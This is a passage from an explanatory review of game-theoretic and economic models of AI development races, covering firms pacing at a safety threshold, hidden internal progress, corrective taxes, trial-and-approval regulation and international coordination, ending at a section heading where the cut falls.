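There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the yearly risk stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold. Systems that are already too capable stay dangerous during a pause until safety work catches up with them. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

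Until then, a firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns:

profit = e^(αA − βB), where α is larger than β

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. This α is unrelated to Polborn's. The examples below use illustrative values of α = 0.30, β = 0.20, k = 0.5 and a discount rate of 15% a year. If both firms race, their profits grow by 0.30 − 0.20, or 10% a year. If both keep to the threshold, they develop half as fast and their profits grow by 5% a year.

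Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing this game. Under the *racing profile*, both firms always go at full speed. Under the *pacing profile*, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed k. If they start above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to draw level, while the leader decides how far to go before stopping to wait.

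### When restraint pays

A stream of profits that grows at a steady rate and has a constant chance of ending each year is worth 1/(discount rate − growth rate + yearly risk) times today's annual profit. At a 15% discount rate, pacing along the threshold, with 5% growth and no risk, is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times today's annual profit. Racing from the threshold, with 10% growth, is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + yearly risk) times today's annual profit. The two are equal when the risk is 5% a year.

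In general, both firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together if:

effective hazard ≥ (1 − k)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.10 = 5% a year

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. The *effective hazard* is the constant yearly risk under which racing from the threshold would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual risk, which may rise over time. For example, with these numbers, if racing raised the yearly risk by about 0.67 percentage points each year, the effective hazard would be 5%.

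This condition compares two outcomes but doesn't determine which one the firms will reach. For that, Fudenberg and Koh need two cutoffs, the lower of which is the same 5%. Below 5%, either firm can switch from pacing to racing and be sure of doing at least as well as in a mutual race, which is better for it than pacing. Above 5%, a firm gains nothing by speeding up, because its rival sees this at once and speeds up too.

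The upper cutoff is (1 − k)α, or 15%. Suppose a firm has a small lead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. By slowing to the threshold, the firm can remove the danger until the rival catches up. But it gives up 15 points of its own profit growth, and the rival does not slow down in return. The firm therefore keeps racing unless the danger is above 15%.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Profiles that are equilibria |
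|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | Pacing |

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with other numbers, in which a firm with a small lead tries pacing against a rival that never stops racing. Its future profits are then worth 0.3396 times its current yearly profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Trying to pace lowers its future profits by only about 1.5%, but a firm that cares only about profit still won't do it.

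The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − k)β, so it widens as each firm's progress does more harm to the other. If β rose from 0.20 to 0.29, the lower cutoff would fall from 5% to 0.5%, while the upper one would stay at 15%. Firms that mostly take customers from each other gain little from racing together, so they can sustain restraint even when the danger is very low, but they can also remain in a race that neither wants.

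Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs, because firms give up less growth while waiting for it. With k at 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 6%. Patient firms also have more reason to pace themselves if the danger grows during a race, because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous years.

Two qualifications weaken the result for high danger. First, the pacing profile includes racing when safety is too far behind. At a yearly risk of 10%, two level firms would wait up to 3.2 years for safety to catch up, but if it needed longer, they would race on and accept the danger. Second, racing is ruled out in the high-danger region only because Fudenberg and Koh require a firm's plan to make sense from every position, including when it is ahead. Two firms that are exactly level, each certain that the other will race, can still be stuck racing. Neither can reduce the danger by slowing down,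 because the other's system would be just as far above the threshold.

Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race. In a version of the model with more general profit functions, each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either stops, both race forever. The threat is believable only if the firms would carry it out, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger never exceeds the upper cutoff. Under that assumption, firms can sustain permanent pacing whenever both prefer it to a mutual race at every point.

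### Hidden progress

All this depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. In practice, AI companies use new systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a system and deploying it. During the lag, the rival can't see the system, and the system brings neither profit nor danger.

A firm that secretly races during a lag of L years gains a lead of L(1 − k) units. Its rival then finds out and races too, but at the same top speed, so the lead is permanent. With the illustrative numbers, a one-year lag gives the cheating firm a lead of half a unit, which raises its profits about 10% above those in a level race for as long as the race continues without a disaster. The temptation to cheat grows with the lag. The next table gives the longest lag at which pacing is still sustainable, calculated with Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

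| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 1.0 years |
| 8% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 12% | 9.6 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

The lags are long because profits in the example change slowly. In an industry where profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times faster, the lags would be a tenth as long, so the one-year lag in the second row would be about five weeks.

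Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest having evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, which tests advanced AI systems, work inside the firms and track what is being built. This would shorten the lag, which would widen the range of conditions in which restraint can last. It would not guarantee restraint, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium in this version of the model at every lag.

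Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse, that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability. The results differ because their teams choose a safety level only once, so a rival cannot respond. When firms can change speed at any time, each can use what it knows about the other's capability to punish it for racing ahead.

In their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop but can't start again. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If firms cannot monitor each other perfectly, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the other will stop first.

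### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, makes a simpler argument for restraint that does not rely on thresholds or monitoring. It considers two sides that each decide once whether to build a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people. If neither side builds it, nothing changes. If only one side builds it, that side dominates the other unless it loses control of its AI, which dooms both. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first.

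Suppose the payoffs are 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for doom, and the builder has a 20% chance of losing control. A side that builds alone then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90, or −10. These numbers are illustrative. Side A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Side B refrains | Side B builds |
|---|---|---|
| Side A refrains | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| Side A builds | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

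This is a stag hunt, because each side does best to match the other. At a 5% chance of doom, building alone would be worth +5, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes where building alone is worth nothing:

crossover probability = W / (W + D)

W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom. If D is nine times W, the crossover is 10%.

The essay argues against the common claim that nobody can stop the race. Hunter Ash makes one version of that claim by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. A country can deter an attack by owning nuclear weapons without firing them. He argues that a country that held back from AI would have no answer to a rival's successful system, so deterrence would require a probability of doom "well north of 50%". By the essay's formula, the threshold is that high only for someone who thinks doom is less bad than winning is good. A builder in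 this game holds back because its own machine is dangerous, not because the other side would retaliate.

The crossover also doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, as the essay points out, because a side that is sure its rival will refrain has no fear of losing. But the size of the loss affects how sure it has to be. In the example, each side should refrain if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to do so. If the loss were 50 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 71%. Ash's fear of losing therefore makes restraint harder to reach, even though it doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

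The required confidence also depends heavily on the risk of doom. With the original payoffs:

| Probability of doom if someone builds | Type of game | How likely the rival must be to refrain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | No likelihood is enough |
| 11% | Stag hunt | 90% |
| 15% | Stag hunt | 63% |
| 20% | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 50% | Stag hunt | 11% |

Just above the crossover, an agreement is possible in principle but needs almost complete trust. The essay's author accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

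*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the same case about states, using the term "trust dilemma". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that whether rivals restrain themselves also depends on how far ahead one side is. In their model, a leading state and a lagging state each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are close and assign a small enough loss to catastrophe, the only equilibrium is a race. With a larger loss, the game can become one of trust, in which they may both race or both pause. With a very large loss, both states pause voluntarily. These cases resemble Fudenberg and Koh's regions.

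But Roussel and colleagues also find a case they call "subversion". The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard takes the risk of cutting corners because it has no other chance of overtaking. Reassuring the laggard would not help. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a mutual pause are currently limited, though they see signs that governments and the public are taking the danger more seriously.

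In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both descriptions of the race could be right in different circumstances. When firms see each other's progress immediately, the middle region is a stag hunt. If the lag in seeing it exceeds the limit in the earlier table, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both still prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing, but each would secretly break away from pacing. Part of the dispute is therefore about how quickly rivals can detect a breakaway and respond to it.

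### When rivals disagree about the risk

The essay's payoffs assume that both sides estimate the danger equally, but real decision-makers' estimates differ. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has declined to give a number but thinks it is probably not negligible.

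Suppose Side A believes the chance of doom is 20% and Side B believes it is 5%, with the same payoffs as before. B expects to gain 5 by building alone, so it builds whatever A does. A knows this and expects −18 if it also builds and −26 if it doesn't, so it builds too, although it thinks the result is terrible and would have joined a mutual pause. One confident rival is therefore enough to start the race, and only evidence about the danger or a change in the payoffs could make that rival hold back.

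The essay infers from the laboratory leaders' statements that, on their own views, cooperation with China should be possible. That also depends on how bad they think doom would be. A leader who puts the risk at 10% and considers doom nine times as bad as winning is good is exactly at the crossover, where she would need to be certain that her rival would hold back. If she considered doom 99 times as bad, she would need only 9% confidence.

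She might also value success more highly than the essay assumes because, as a commenter points out, success might save her from dying of old age. If the winner shared its cures, losing would be less bad, and at a low enough risk both sides might prefer a race to a mutual pause. Game theorists call this a *deadlock*. Fudenberg and Koh's low-danger region is similar, because both firms earn more there by racing. Neither side in a deadlock would gain from an agreement to slow down. Anyone who wanted to stop such a race would have to show that the rivals had misjudged the risk or ignored the danger to others.

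### Why greater danger deters in one model and not in the other

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher probability of catastrophe makes restraint easier to sustain. In Tan's model of the "suicide region", making a catastrophe worse without changing its probability has no effect on when countries deploy. The two results partly concern different quantities, because Fudenberg and Koh vary the probability while the loss is always the firm's entire future profit. A higher probability raises the threshold for deployment in Tan's model too.

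A deeper difference is what happens if one side holds back. In Tan's model, the other side deploys anyway, so waiting leaves the danger unchanged. The same is true in Fudenberg and Koh's model when two firms are exactly level and one is sure to keep racing. The other firm then races too, even if the risk is 50% a year, because slowing down would not lower the danger.

Danger deters firms in their model because they can be in other situations. A firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by itself for a while. A firm whose rival is pacing knows that the rival will race only if provoked, so it can avoid the danger by restraining itself.

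Timing also matters. Tan's race ends with a single deployment, after which the loser can do nothing. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no end, so a firm that breaks away for a week gains a week's lead and then faces a rival at full speed. Their model reasonably describes companies that release a slightly better system every few months. It fits poorly if one last step could decide the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the essay also quotes, fears such a step and warns that "breakout" from any treaty would be too easy.

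Rivals may still hold back even if the first superintelligence settles the race for good. The philosophical essay makes that assumption too, yet it finds an equilibrium in which nobody builds because, unlike Tan, it doesn't assume that the rival will go ahead. Whether danger deters a real government or company therefore depends largely on what it believes about its rival, and neither model covers how such beliefs form.

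### What firms leave out when they pace themselves

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms restrain themselves to protect their profits, because a disaster costs them only their future income. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also took losses to society into account.

If full speed adds the same amount to the growth of profits and of consumption, Jones's planner will, by a rough comparison, tolerate only about a sixth of the yearly risk that the firms will. This is because a firm loses one year's profit when a disaster takes away a year of its future, while an average American who loses a year of life loses something worth about six years of consumption. The table uses today's value of a year of life and assumes that pacing is safe.

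| Growth that racing adds to profits | Growth that racing adds to consumption | Firms prefer pacing above a yearly risk of | Planner prefers pacing above a yearly risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 points | 5% | 0.8% |
| 5 points | 30 points | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 points | 5 points | 0.5% | 0.8% |

In the first row, firms race at every level of risk between 0.8% and 5%, where the planner would have them pace. Between 5% and 15%, they may still race if each expects the other to. The executives would die in a disaster too, so if they decided for themselves rather than for their shareholders, they might stop racing at a level of risk closer to the planner's 0.8%.

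Firms can restrain themselves too much as well as too little. The second row shows that the firms and the planner agree if the public gains six times as much from speed as the firms do. In the third, rivalry is so strong that racing hardly raises the firms' combined profits. The firms might then pace at a risk of 0.6%, even though the planner would accept that risk for faster growth.

Firms that cooperate may also settle on taking turns, which is more dangerous than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which one firm races while the other waits, and each earns high profits during its time as leader. With a discount rate of 15% and α at 0.30, this equilibrium exists at any constant yearly risk from 5% to 15%, and both firms earn more from it than from pacing along the threshold. But the leading firm goes above the threshold, which exposes the public to a danger that pacing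 would have avoided.

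## Whether a national government can bring competing firms to the optimum

Firms that limit their speed to protect their profits may still take risks that the public would refuse. A national government can change what firms gain from speed or forbid some of what they do. If it knew the planner's optimum and could enforce it, it could act as the planner, at least for firms within its borders.

The standard economic remedy for an externality is a *corrective tax*, also called a Pigouvian tax. It charges each firm for the harm it does to others, so that the firm's most profitable choice is also the planner's. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023) works out what such taxes would look like for AI.

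### When each industry should adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors. Each uses an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case a disaster occurs at some unknown date and every sector using the technology at that point starts to suffer damage. Some sectors can switch back to the old technology, but others cannot. Schools, they suggest, might be unable to give up AI chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

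As long as no disaster happens, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that the technology is harmful starts at 20% and falls to 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. If the technology is harmful, the disaster has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back.

The planner moves a sector to the new technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss. With the notation simplified, the condition is:

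new − old > h · [old/(ρ − g_old) + (d − 1) · new/(ρ − g_new)]

Here "new" and "old" are the sector's yearly output with each technology, g_new and g_old are the growth rates of that output, and ρ is the discount rate. The damage, d, is a multiple of the new technology's output, and h is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The brackets contain what a stuck sector loses: the old output it can no longer return to, and the amount by which the damage exceeds what it now produces.

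Suppose a sector has a d of 3, its output grows by 2.6% a year with AI and 2% without it, and the discount rate is 4%. By year 35, the new technology produces about 123 for every 100 from the old one, a gain of 23 a year. Getting stuck would mean a total loss of about 22,600, but the chance of that has fallen to 0.1% a year, so the expected loss is also about 23 a year. The sector should therefore switch at around that time.

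Firms follow the same rule, except that they replace d with the part of the damage they bear themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman let damage range from one to five times output across sectors and, as an illustration, suppose that firms bear only the square root of that multiple. Firms in a sector where damage is four times output therefore take account of only two times output. Acemoglu and Lensman report that the planner would take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere if output grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The table gives more detail, calculated with their formulas.

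| Years until adoption by | Planner, 2.6% growth | Firms, 2.6% growth | Planner, 3.8% growth | Firms, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first sectors | 18 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Half of all sectors | 35 | 27 | 48 | 33 |
| All sectors | 43 | 31 | 59 | 40 |

Firms adopt too early everywhere except in the least harmful sectors, and the error is largest where the damage would be greatest.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth makes the planner start adopting the technology sooner but finish later, whereas in Jones's model it leads the planner to use more AI. The results differ because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Raising growth from 2.6% to 3.8% multiplies the present value of permanent damage by seven, while a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The abstract of the published version,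 *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), limits the result to damages that are large and proportional to the technology's productivity. The *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that if damages stay fixed as the technology improves, faster growth raises the best rate of adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman think proportional damage fits many of the feared harms of AI better.

The long delays also depend on assumptions that favour waiting. The planner learns about the technology's possible harms at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. If use revealed the harms, early adoption could be worth more, provided sectors could reverse it. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so with a discount rate of 4% it cannot describe the 10% growth that Jones considers. The disaster in the model destroys output without killing anyone. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that nobody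 knows the values of the main parameters with any precision.

### Sector taxes, uniform taxes and temporary bans

The tax that corrects a sector's timing equals the expected damage that its firms ignore:

tax = h · (d − f) · new/(ρ − g_new)

where f is the damage that the firms bear themselves. The next table shows the tax as a share of a sector's output, with growth of 2.6%.

| Damage, as a multiple of output | Part that firms bear | Tax in year 20 | Tax in year 30 | Tax in year 40 |
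|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 42% | 26% | 16% |

To set these rates, a government would need to know the damage each sector might do and how much of it the sector's firms already take into account. A single rate for the whole economy would be easier to set, and in this example it would also reach the optimum if the government always set it for the sector that ought to be switching at that moment. The rate would rise from zero in year 18 to 9% in year 35 and 14% in year 43. Less harmful sectors would pay more than their own harm justified, but they would still adopt on time.

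This works only because firms in the more harmful sectors also bear more damage themselves, so firms adopt in the same order as the planner would, but too soon. In reality, firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

As an illustration, suppose a media sector does damage of 5 but bears only 1 of it, while a finance sector does damage of 2 and bears 1.8.

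| | Media adopts in year | Finance adopts in year |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 18 | 27 |
| Planner optimum | 43 | 29 |

Under any uniform tax, media would still adopt first, because its firms have less to lose. A tax high enough to delay media until year 43 would delay finance even longer, to at least 14 years past its optimal date. The *Online Appendix* confirms that a uniform tax can restore the optimum only if firms would adopt in the same order as the planner.

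A temporary ban can change the order in which sectors adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting sectors below a threshold of potential damage adopt freely, while the rest wait until a fixed date. They call this a *regulatory sandbox*, a term that other economists and regulators use for a supervised trial. In the example, if the government banned AI in media until year 43 and left finance alone, media would adopt exactly on time and finance two years early. Adding a uniform tax of about 2% of output in the meantime would correct the timing in finance as well.

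If firms in every sector ignore part of the damage, some policy of this kind provably improves on no regulation. The government still has to identify the most harmful sectors, but it needs only a rough ranking and a date, which is much less than the tax formula requires.

### Why a developer may not respond to the tax as intended

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that firms and the government agree about the odds of a disaster. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, drop that assumption. In their model, a single developer has built a system that may harm people who do not use it, and is more optimistic about the system than the regulator is.

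Suppose a system is worth 100 to its users, who pay that much for it, and would do 2,000 of harm to the public if it proved unsafe. The regulator estimates a 10% chance that it is unsafe. The expected harm is then 200, so the system should stay off the market. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what several charges would achieve.

| Charge | Developer's estimate of the risk | What it expects to pay | Does it release? |
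|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm that occurs | 10% | 200 | No |
| All the harm that occurs | 2% | 40 | Yes |
| The harm that occurs, up to its revenue of 100 | 10% | 10 | Yes |
| The regulator's estimate of expected harm, in advance | 2% | 200 | No |

The second row shows the effect of optimism, and the third shows the effect of *limited liability*, the legal protection that stops a company from owing more than it has. Either alone makes a charge for actual harm fail. Liability for a catastrophe, which Tan proposes for countries racing to deploy, has the same weakness.

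A regulator could offset the developer's optimism by charging five times the harm that occurs, so that the developer would again expect to pay 200. But the regulator would have to know that the developer's estimate was 2%. If it asked, the developer would have an incentive to claim a higher estimate, such as 10%, because that would lower the charge.

A charge in advance avoids both problems in the last row, and it would deter the release even if the regulator could take no more than the developer's whole revenue. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the charge fails earlier, when the developer decides how many people should try the system first. A developer who expects good news from a trial values it more and so wants a larger one. In one version of their formula, a developer who expects twice as much future gain from a trial as the regulator does will include four times as many people. A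 tax that corrected this would again have to depend on the developer's private beliefs.

Their case against taxes therefore rests only on the size of the trial, which even their best tax gets wrong when beliefs are hidden. That tax still gets the final release right, because the regulator charges nothing if the trial shows that the system is good for society and takes all the revenue if it does not. They also note that a tax could match their preferred policy if it confiscated the revenue of any developer who departed from the optimum, though such a tax would in effect be a prohibition.

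### Trials followed by approval

Their preferred policy has two stages. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or must start with a limited number of users, which software companies call *beta testing*. After seeing the results, the regulator either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In the 2026 model, this policy achieves the planner's optimum even though the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

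No developer in the model is more worried than the regulator, so every developer wants a trial at least as large as the optimal one. A limit set at the optimal size therefore leads them all to choose that size. If the model included an overly cautious developer, the limit would not stop it from running a smaller trial.

Guerreiro and colleagues see early signs of such trials in practice. In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model, under an initiative called Project Glasswing, to learn about the risks before a wider release. In their economic model, a developer also chooses to run a trial when it sees enough danger to itself, but without regulation it still releases some systems that the planner would hold back.

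The approach suits harms that grow with the number of users and stop when the developer withdraws the system, such as fraud or political polarization. It is much less suited to the catastrophe Jones considers, human extinction. A trial with 1% of the eventual users might carry far more than 1% of the extinction risk, since one escaped system could be enough to cause it. A dangerous system might also do harm inside the laboratory before anyone outside had tried it. If nobody can reverse a release, trials have no value in the model, and the regulator allows a system only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. This rule is equivalent to the planner's risk cutoff, whose value is uncertain.

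The 2026 model also takes the system as given. In an earlier version of the paper, last revised in 2024, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how far to go beyond existing technology, with more ambitious systems carrying more uncertain harms. Trials and approval then fall short of the optimum, because the developer may build something too risky before the regulator sees it. The policy achieves only the *second best*, which is the best outcome available when some condition of the planner optimum cannot be met.

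A regulator could try to prevent this by announcing that it would approve only systems at the best level of ambition. But once a developer had paid for a more ambitious system, and a trial had shown it to be useful, refusing it would make society worse off. The regulator would be tempted to approve it, and a developer who foresaw this would ignore the announcement.

Stricter control over release can lead to more ambitious technology. In one numerical example, an unregulated developer chooses an ambition level of 0.6 and releases the system at once. A planner who also had to release at once would choose 0.16. A planner who could test first would choose 10.7, because it could withdraw the system if the trial went badly.

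### What a race adds to the government's task

None of these models includes a race. Acemoglu and Lensman model one representative firm in each sector, which decides when to adopt an existing technology, and Guerreiro and colleagues model one developer with no rivals. At the frontier, several companies compete to build the technology, and a tax equal to the damage does not remove each one's fear of losing the prize.

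In the example that introduced the prisoner's dilemma, a firm earned 2 by going slow and 3 by going fast, and a fast firm harmed its rival by 2. Suppose a fast firm also takes a prize of 2 from a slow rival.

| | Firm B slow | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slow | 2, 2 | −2, 5 |
| Firm A fast | 5, −2 | 1, 1 |

A tax of 2 on going fast would have stopped the original race, but here both firms would still go fast. If its rival goes slow, a firm gets 3 after tax by going fast and 2 by going slow. If its rival goes fast, it gets −1 after tax by going fast and −2 by going slow. The tax has to exceed 3 to work. A tax of 4, which equals the full loss a fast firm imposes on a slow rival, including both the lost prize and the harm, would make both firms go slow.

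A government could therefore use a corrective tax in a race, but it would have to estimate the value of winning as well as the danger. If the government instead set the same limit for every firm, as in Gan's common rule for laboratories, it would not need to estimate the value of winning. It would still have to choose the limit and check that every firm kept to it.

Competition can make that checking harder. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a model by Callander and Li in which firms know more than the regulator about what a new technology will do. An established firm gains only from innovations that improve on the present situation, so its interests partly match the regulator's. A newcomer has nothing to protect and pushes for approval whenever it would profit. With more competition, the regulator gets less reliable information and approves fewer beneficial innovations.

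Regulators also start with less expertise and equipment than the companies they supervise. According to a count cited in the 2024 revision, companies had built 71 large AI models on their own and six with universities, while governments had built two. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that testing and approval would require heavy public investment in computing power and skilled staff.

Even a well-equipped regulator might not act as the planner would. Guerreiro and colleagues warn of *regulatory capture*, in which dominant firms shape the rules to suit themselves. For example, a company that helped write the approval test could make it easier for its own systems to pass than for a newcomer's. Buchanan's doubts about benevolent despots also apply to an AI regulator as much as to a finance ministry.

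A national regulator still has considerable reach when the leading firms are based in its country, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are in the United States. It could end a race among those four by binding them all at once, which no single firm can do. But its authority would stop at the border, and it would have little reason to count deaths abroad. Even with perfect regulation at home, the country would therefore be in the same position as the two countries in the earlier example, which both used too much AI.

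### Whether the laws in force put a price on risk

Guerreiro and colleagues contrast the European Union, which mainly limits what developers may do, with the United States, which relies more on courts and consumer protection agencies to act after harm has occurred. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses outright and provides for supervised trials. The American approach resembles a charge for actual damage. They think it is suitable when developers know the risks better than regulators do and courts can make developers pay, while the European approach is suitable when developers and regulators disagree about the risks or liability is hard to enforce.

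The AI Act also lets the European Commission fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could therefore owe up to $600 million. But the fine applies only to breaches of the Act's duties, so two companies that comply both pay nothing, even if one's model is ten times as dangerous as the other's. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which resembles the second stage of the policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, but the Act does not require developers of these models to get approval before release.

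California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These duties give the state and the public information that regulators would need to set a corrective tax or run an approval system, but the developer still decides how much risk to take. A law requiring independent audits would also leave that decision to the developer unless a failed audit could stop a release.

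None of these laws charges a developer more for creating more danger, so none is a corrective tax. Ordinary liability comes closest, since a developer with a riskier system should expect to pay more in damages. For small and traceable harms, that expectation may be enough to change what companies do. The incentive weakens as the possible harm grows beyond what a company owns, and insurance may not cover the rest. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from the liability cover they sell to companies.

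## Whether competing states share an optimum and could reach it

A government can tax a company, test its systems or shut it down, but no authority can do the same to a government. States could therefore reach a planner's optimum only by agreement, and they may disagree about what the optimum is. In Jones's model, poorer people accept larger gambles than richer people do. If governments share their citizens' preferences, poor and rich countries will want different amounts of AI even when they agree about the danger.

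### Whose optimum it would be

Suppose two countries have equal populations, and everyone consumes $40,000 a year in one and $20,000 in the other. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption in the richer country and 2.5 in the poorer one, as in the earlier comparison of individuals. Suppose also that each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% in both countries, whoever runs the AI, so they have nothing to compete over. The richer country would start using AI only if the yearly risk of extinction were below 1.67%, and the poorer one only if it were below 4%.

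A planner for both countries has to weigh one against the other. It could add up everyone's utility, or it could treat an extra dollar as equally valuable in both countries, as cost-benefit studies often do. Here, the second method gives the utility of a person in the poorer country a quarter of the weight of a person's in the richer one. The table shows how many years of AI use the planner would choose under each method. The calculation uses Jones's formula but is not in his paper.

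| Yearly risk | Richer country | Poorer country | Planner who adds up utility | Planner who values dollars equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 | 11.5 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| 2% | 0 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 3% | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |

Facts about AI cannot settle which planner is right, so a single optimum for the world depends on a judgement about how to weigh the interests of rich and poor, and either country could reject that judgement.

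The two countries might still strike a bargain. At a risk of 2%, the poorer country would give up its 5.4 years of AI use for about $2,700 per person per year, and the richer country would pay up to about $7,700 to avoid the danger. But the payments would have to continue, because a country with $22,700 per person would still want AI at that risk. The richer country would also want proof that the poorer one had given up AI.

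Jones's formula cannot represent the poorest people, and it also gives implausible values for whole countries. Many countries have average consumption below about $11,400 a year. Below that level, the formula values a year of life at less than a year's consumption, even though a person who dies loses that consumption. The example also assumes that growth reaches everyone. A poor country that shared the danger but not the growth would have no reason to accept any risk.

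In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) ask in which direction the prospect of superintelligence should move each actor from its starting point, rather than choosing one standard for everyone. For example, governments with very different values all have reason to work harder on safety and on preventing coordination failure. They will still differ over speed, because people who care a great deal about their own survival may want AI soon enough to save them. In the example above, both countries and both planners would leave AI unused at any yearly risk above 4%, so they could agree not to use it above that level without agreeing on an optimum.

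### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Two states that agreed about acceptable risk could still race if each feared the other's victory. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines such a race over many periods. In a 2022 draft, each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 that rises by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait or use any version of the technology up to its level. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to bring victory but also to cause a disaster, because the state has had the least time to understand it. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

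A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by between 0 and 1, depending on the enmity between the states. Since losing is never as bad as a disaster, both states would like the race to be run safely.

Safety research can do harm, as a simple example that is not from the paper shows. Suppose enmity is 0.3 and that if both states wait, each has an even chance of winning safely. Waiting then gives each an expected loss of 0.15. A state that could win at once by using a risky system would do so if the chance of disaster were below 15%. If researchers cut that chance from 16% to 14%, a state would stop waiting and use the system. The actual risk of disaster would rise from zero to 14%, and the two states' combined expected loss would rise from 0.30 to 0.54.

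A planner would never be worse off with a safer technology, since it could keep using the technology as before. Rivals can be made worse off, because each responds to its own gain and ignores the other's loss. Stafford and colleagues call this response *risk compensation*. In one of their examples, also with an enmity of 0.3, both states use their most powerful versions throughout the race if each such use carries a risk below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither uses any version while one of them is behind, provided they settle on the safest equilibrium. Under that condition, reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would lead both states to start using their most powerful versions while one is still behind.

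Once states are using the most powerful version, further improvements in safety reduce the total risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they will use that version even when the technology is very dangerous. Safety research is most likely to raise the total risk when states are holding back only out of fear of the technology, and the improvement is too small to offset the extra risk they take once they are less afraid.

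The model also has an unexpected result about close races. When enmity is moderate or the state behind is not very capable, that state takes fewer risks until it catches up, so the danger rises when the race becomes close. A capable state with a bitter enemy instead cuts corners while it is behind, because it has little hope of winning otherwise, and becomes more careful once it draws level.

### When knowing more about a rival raises the risk

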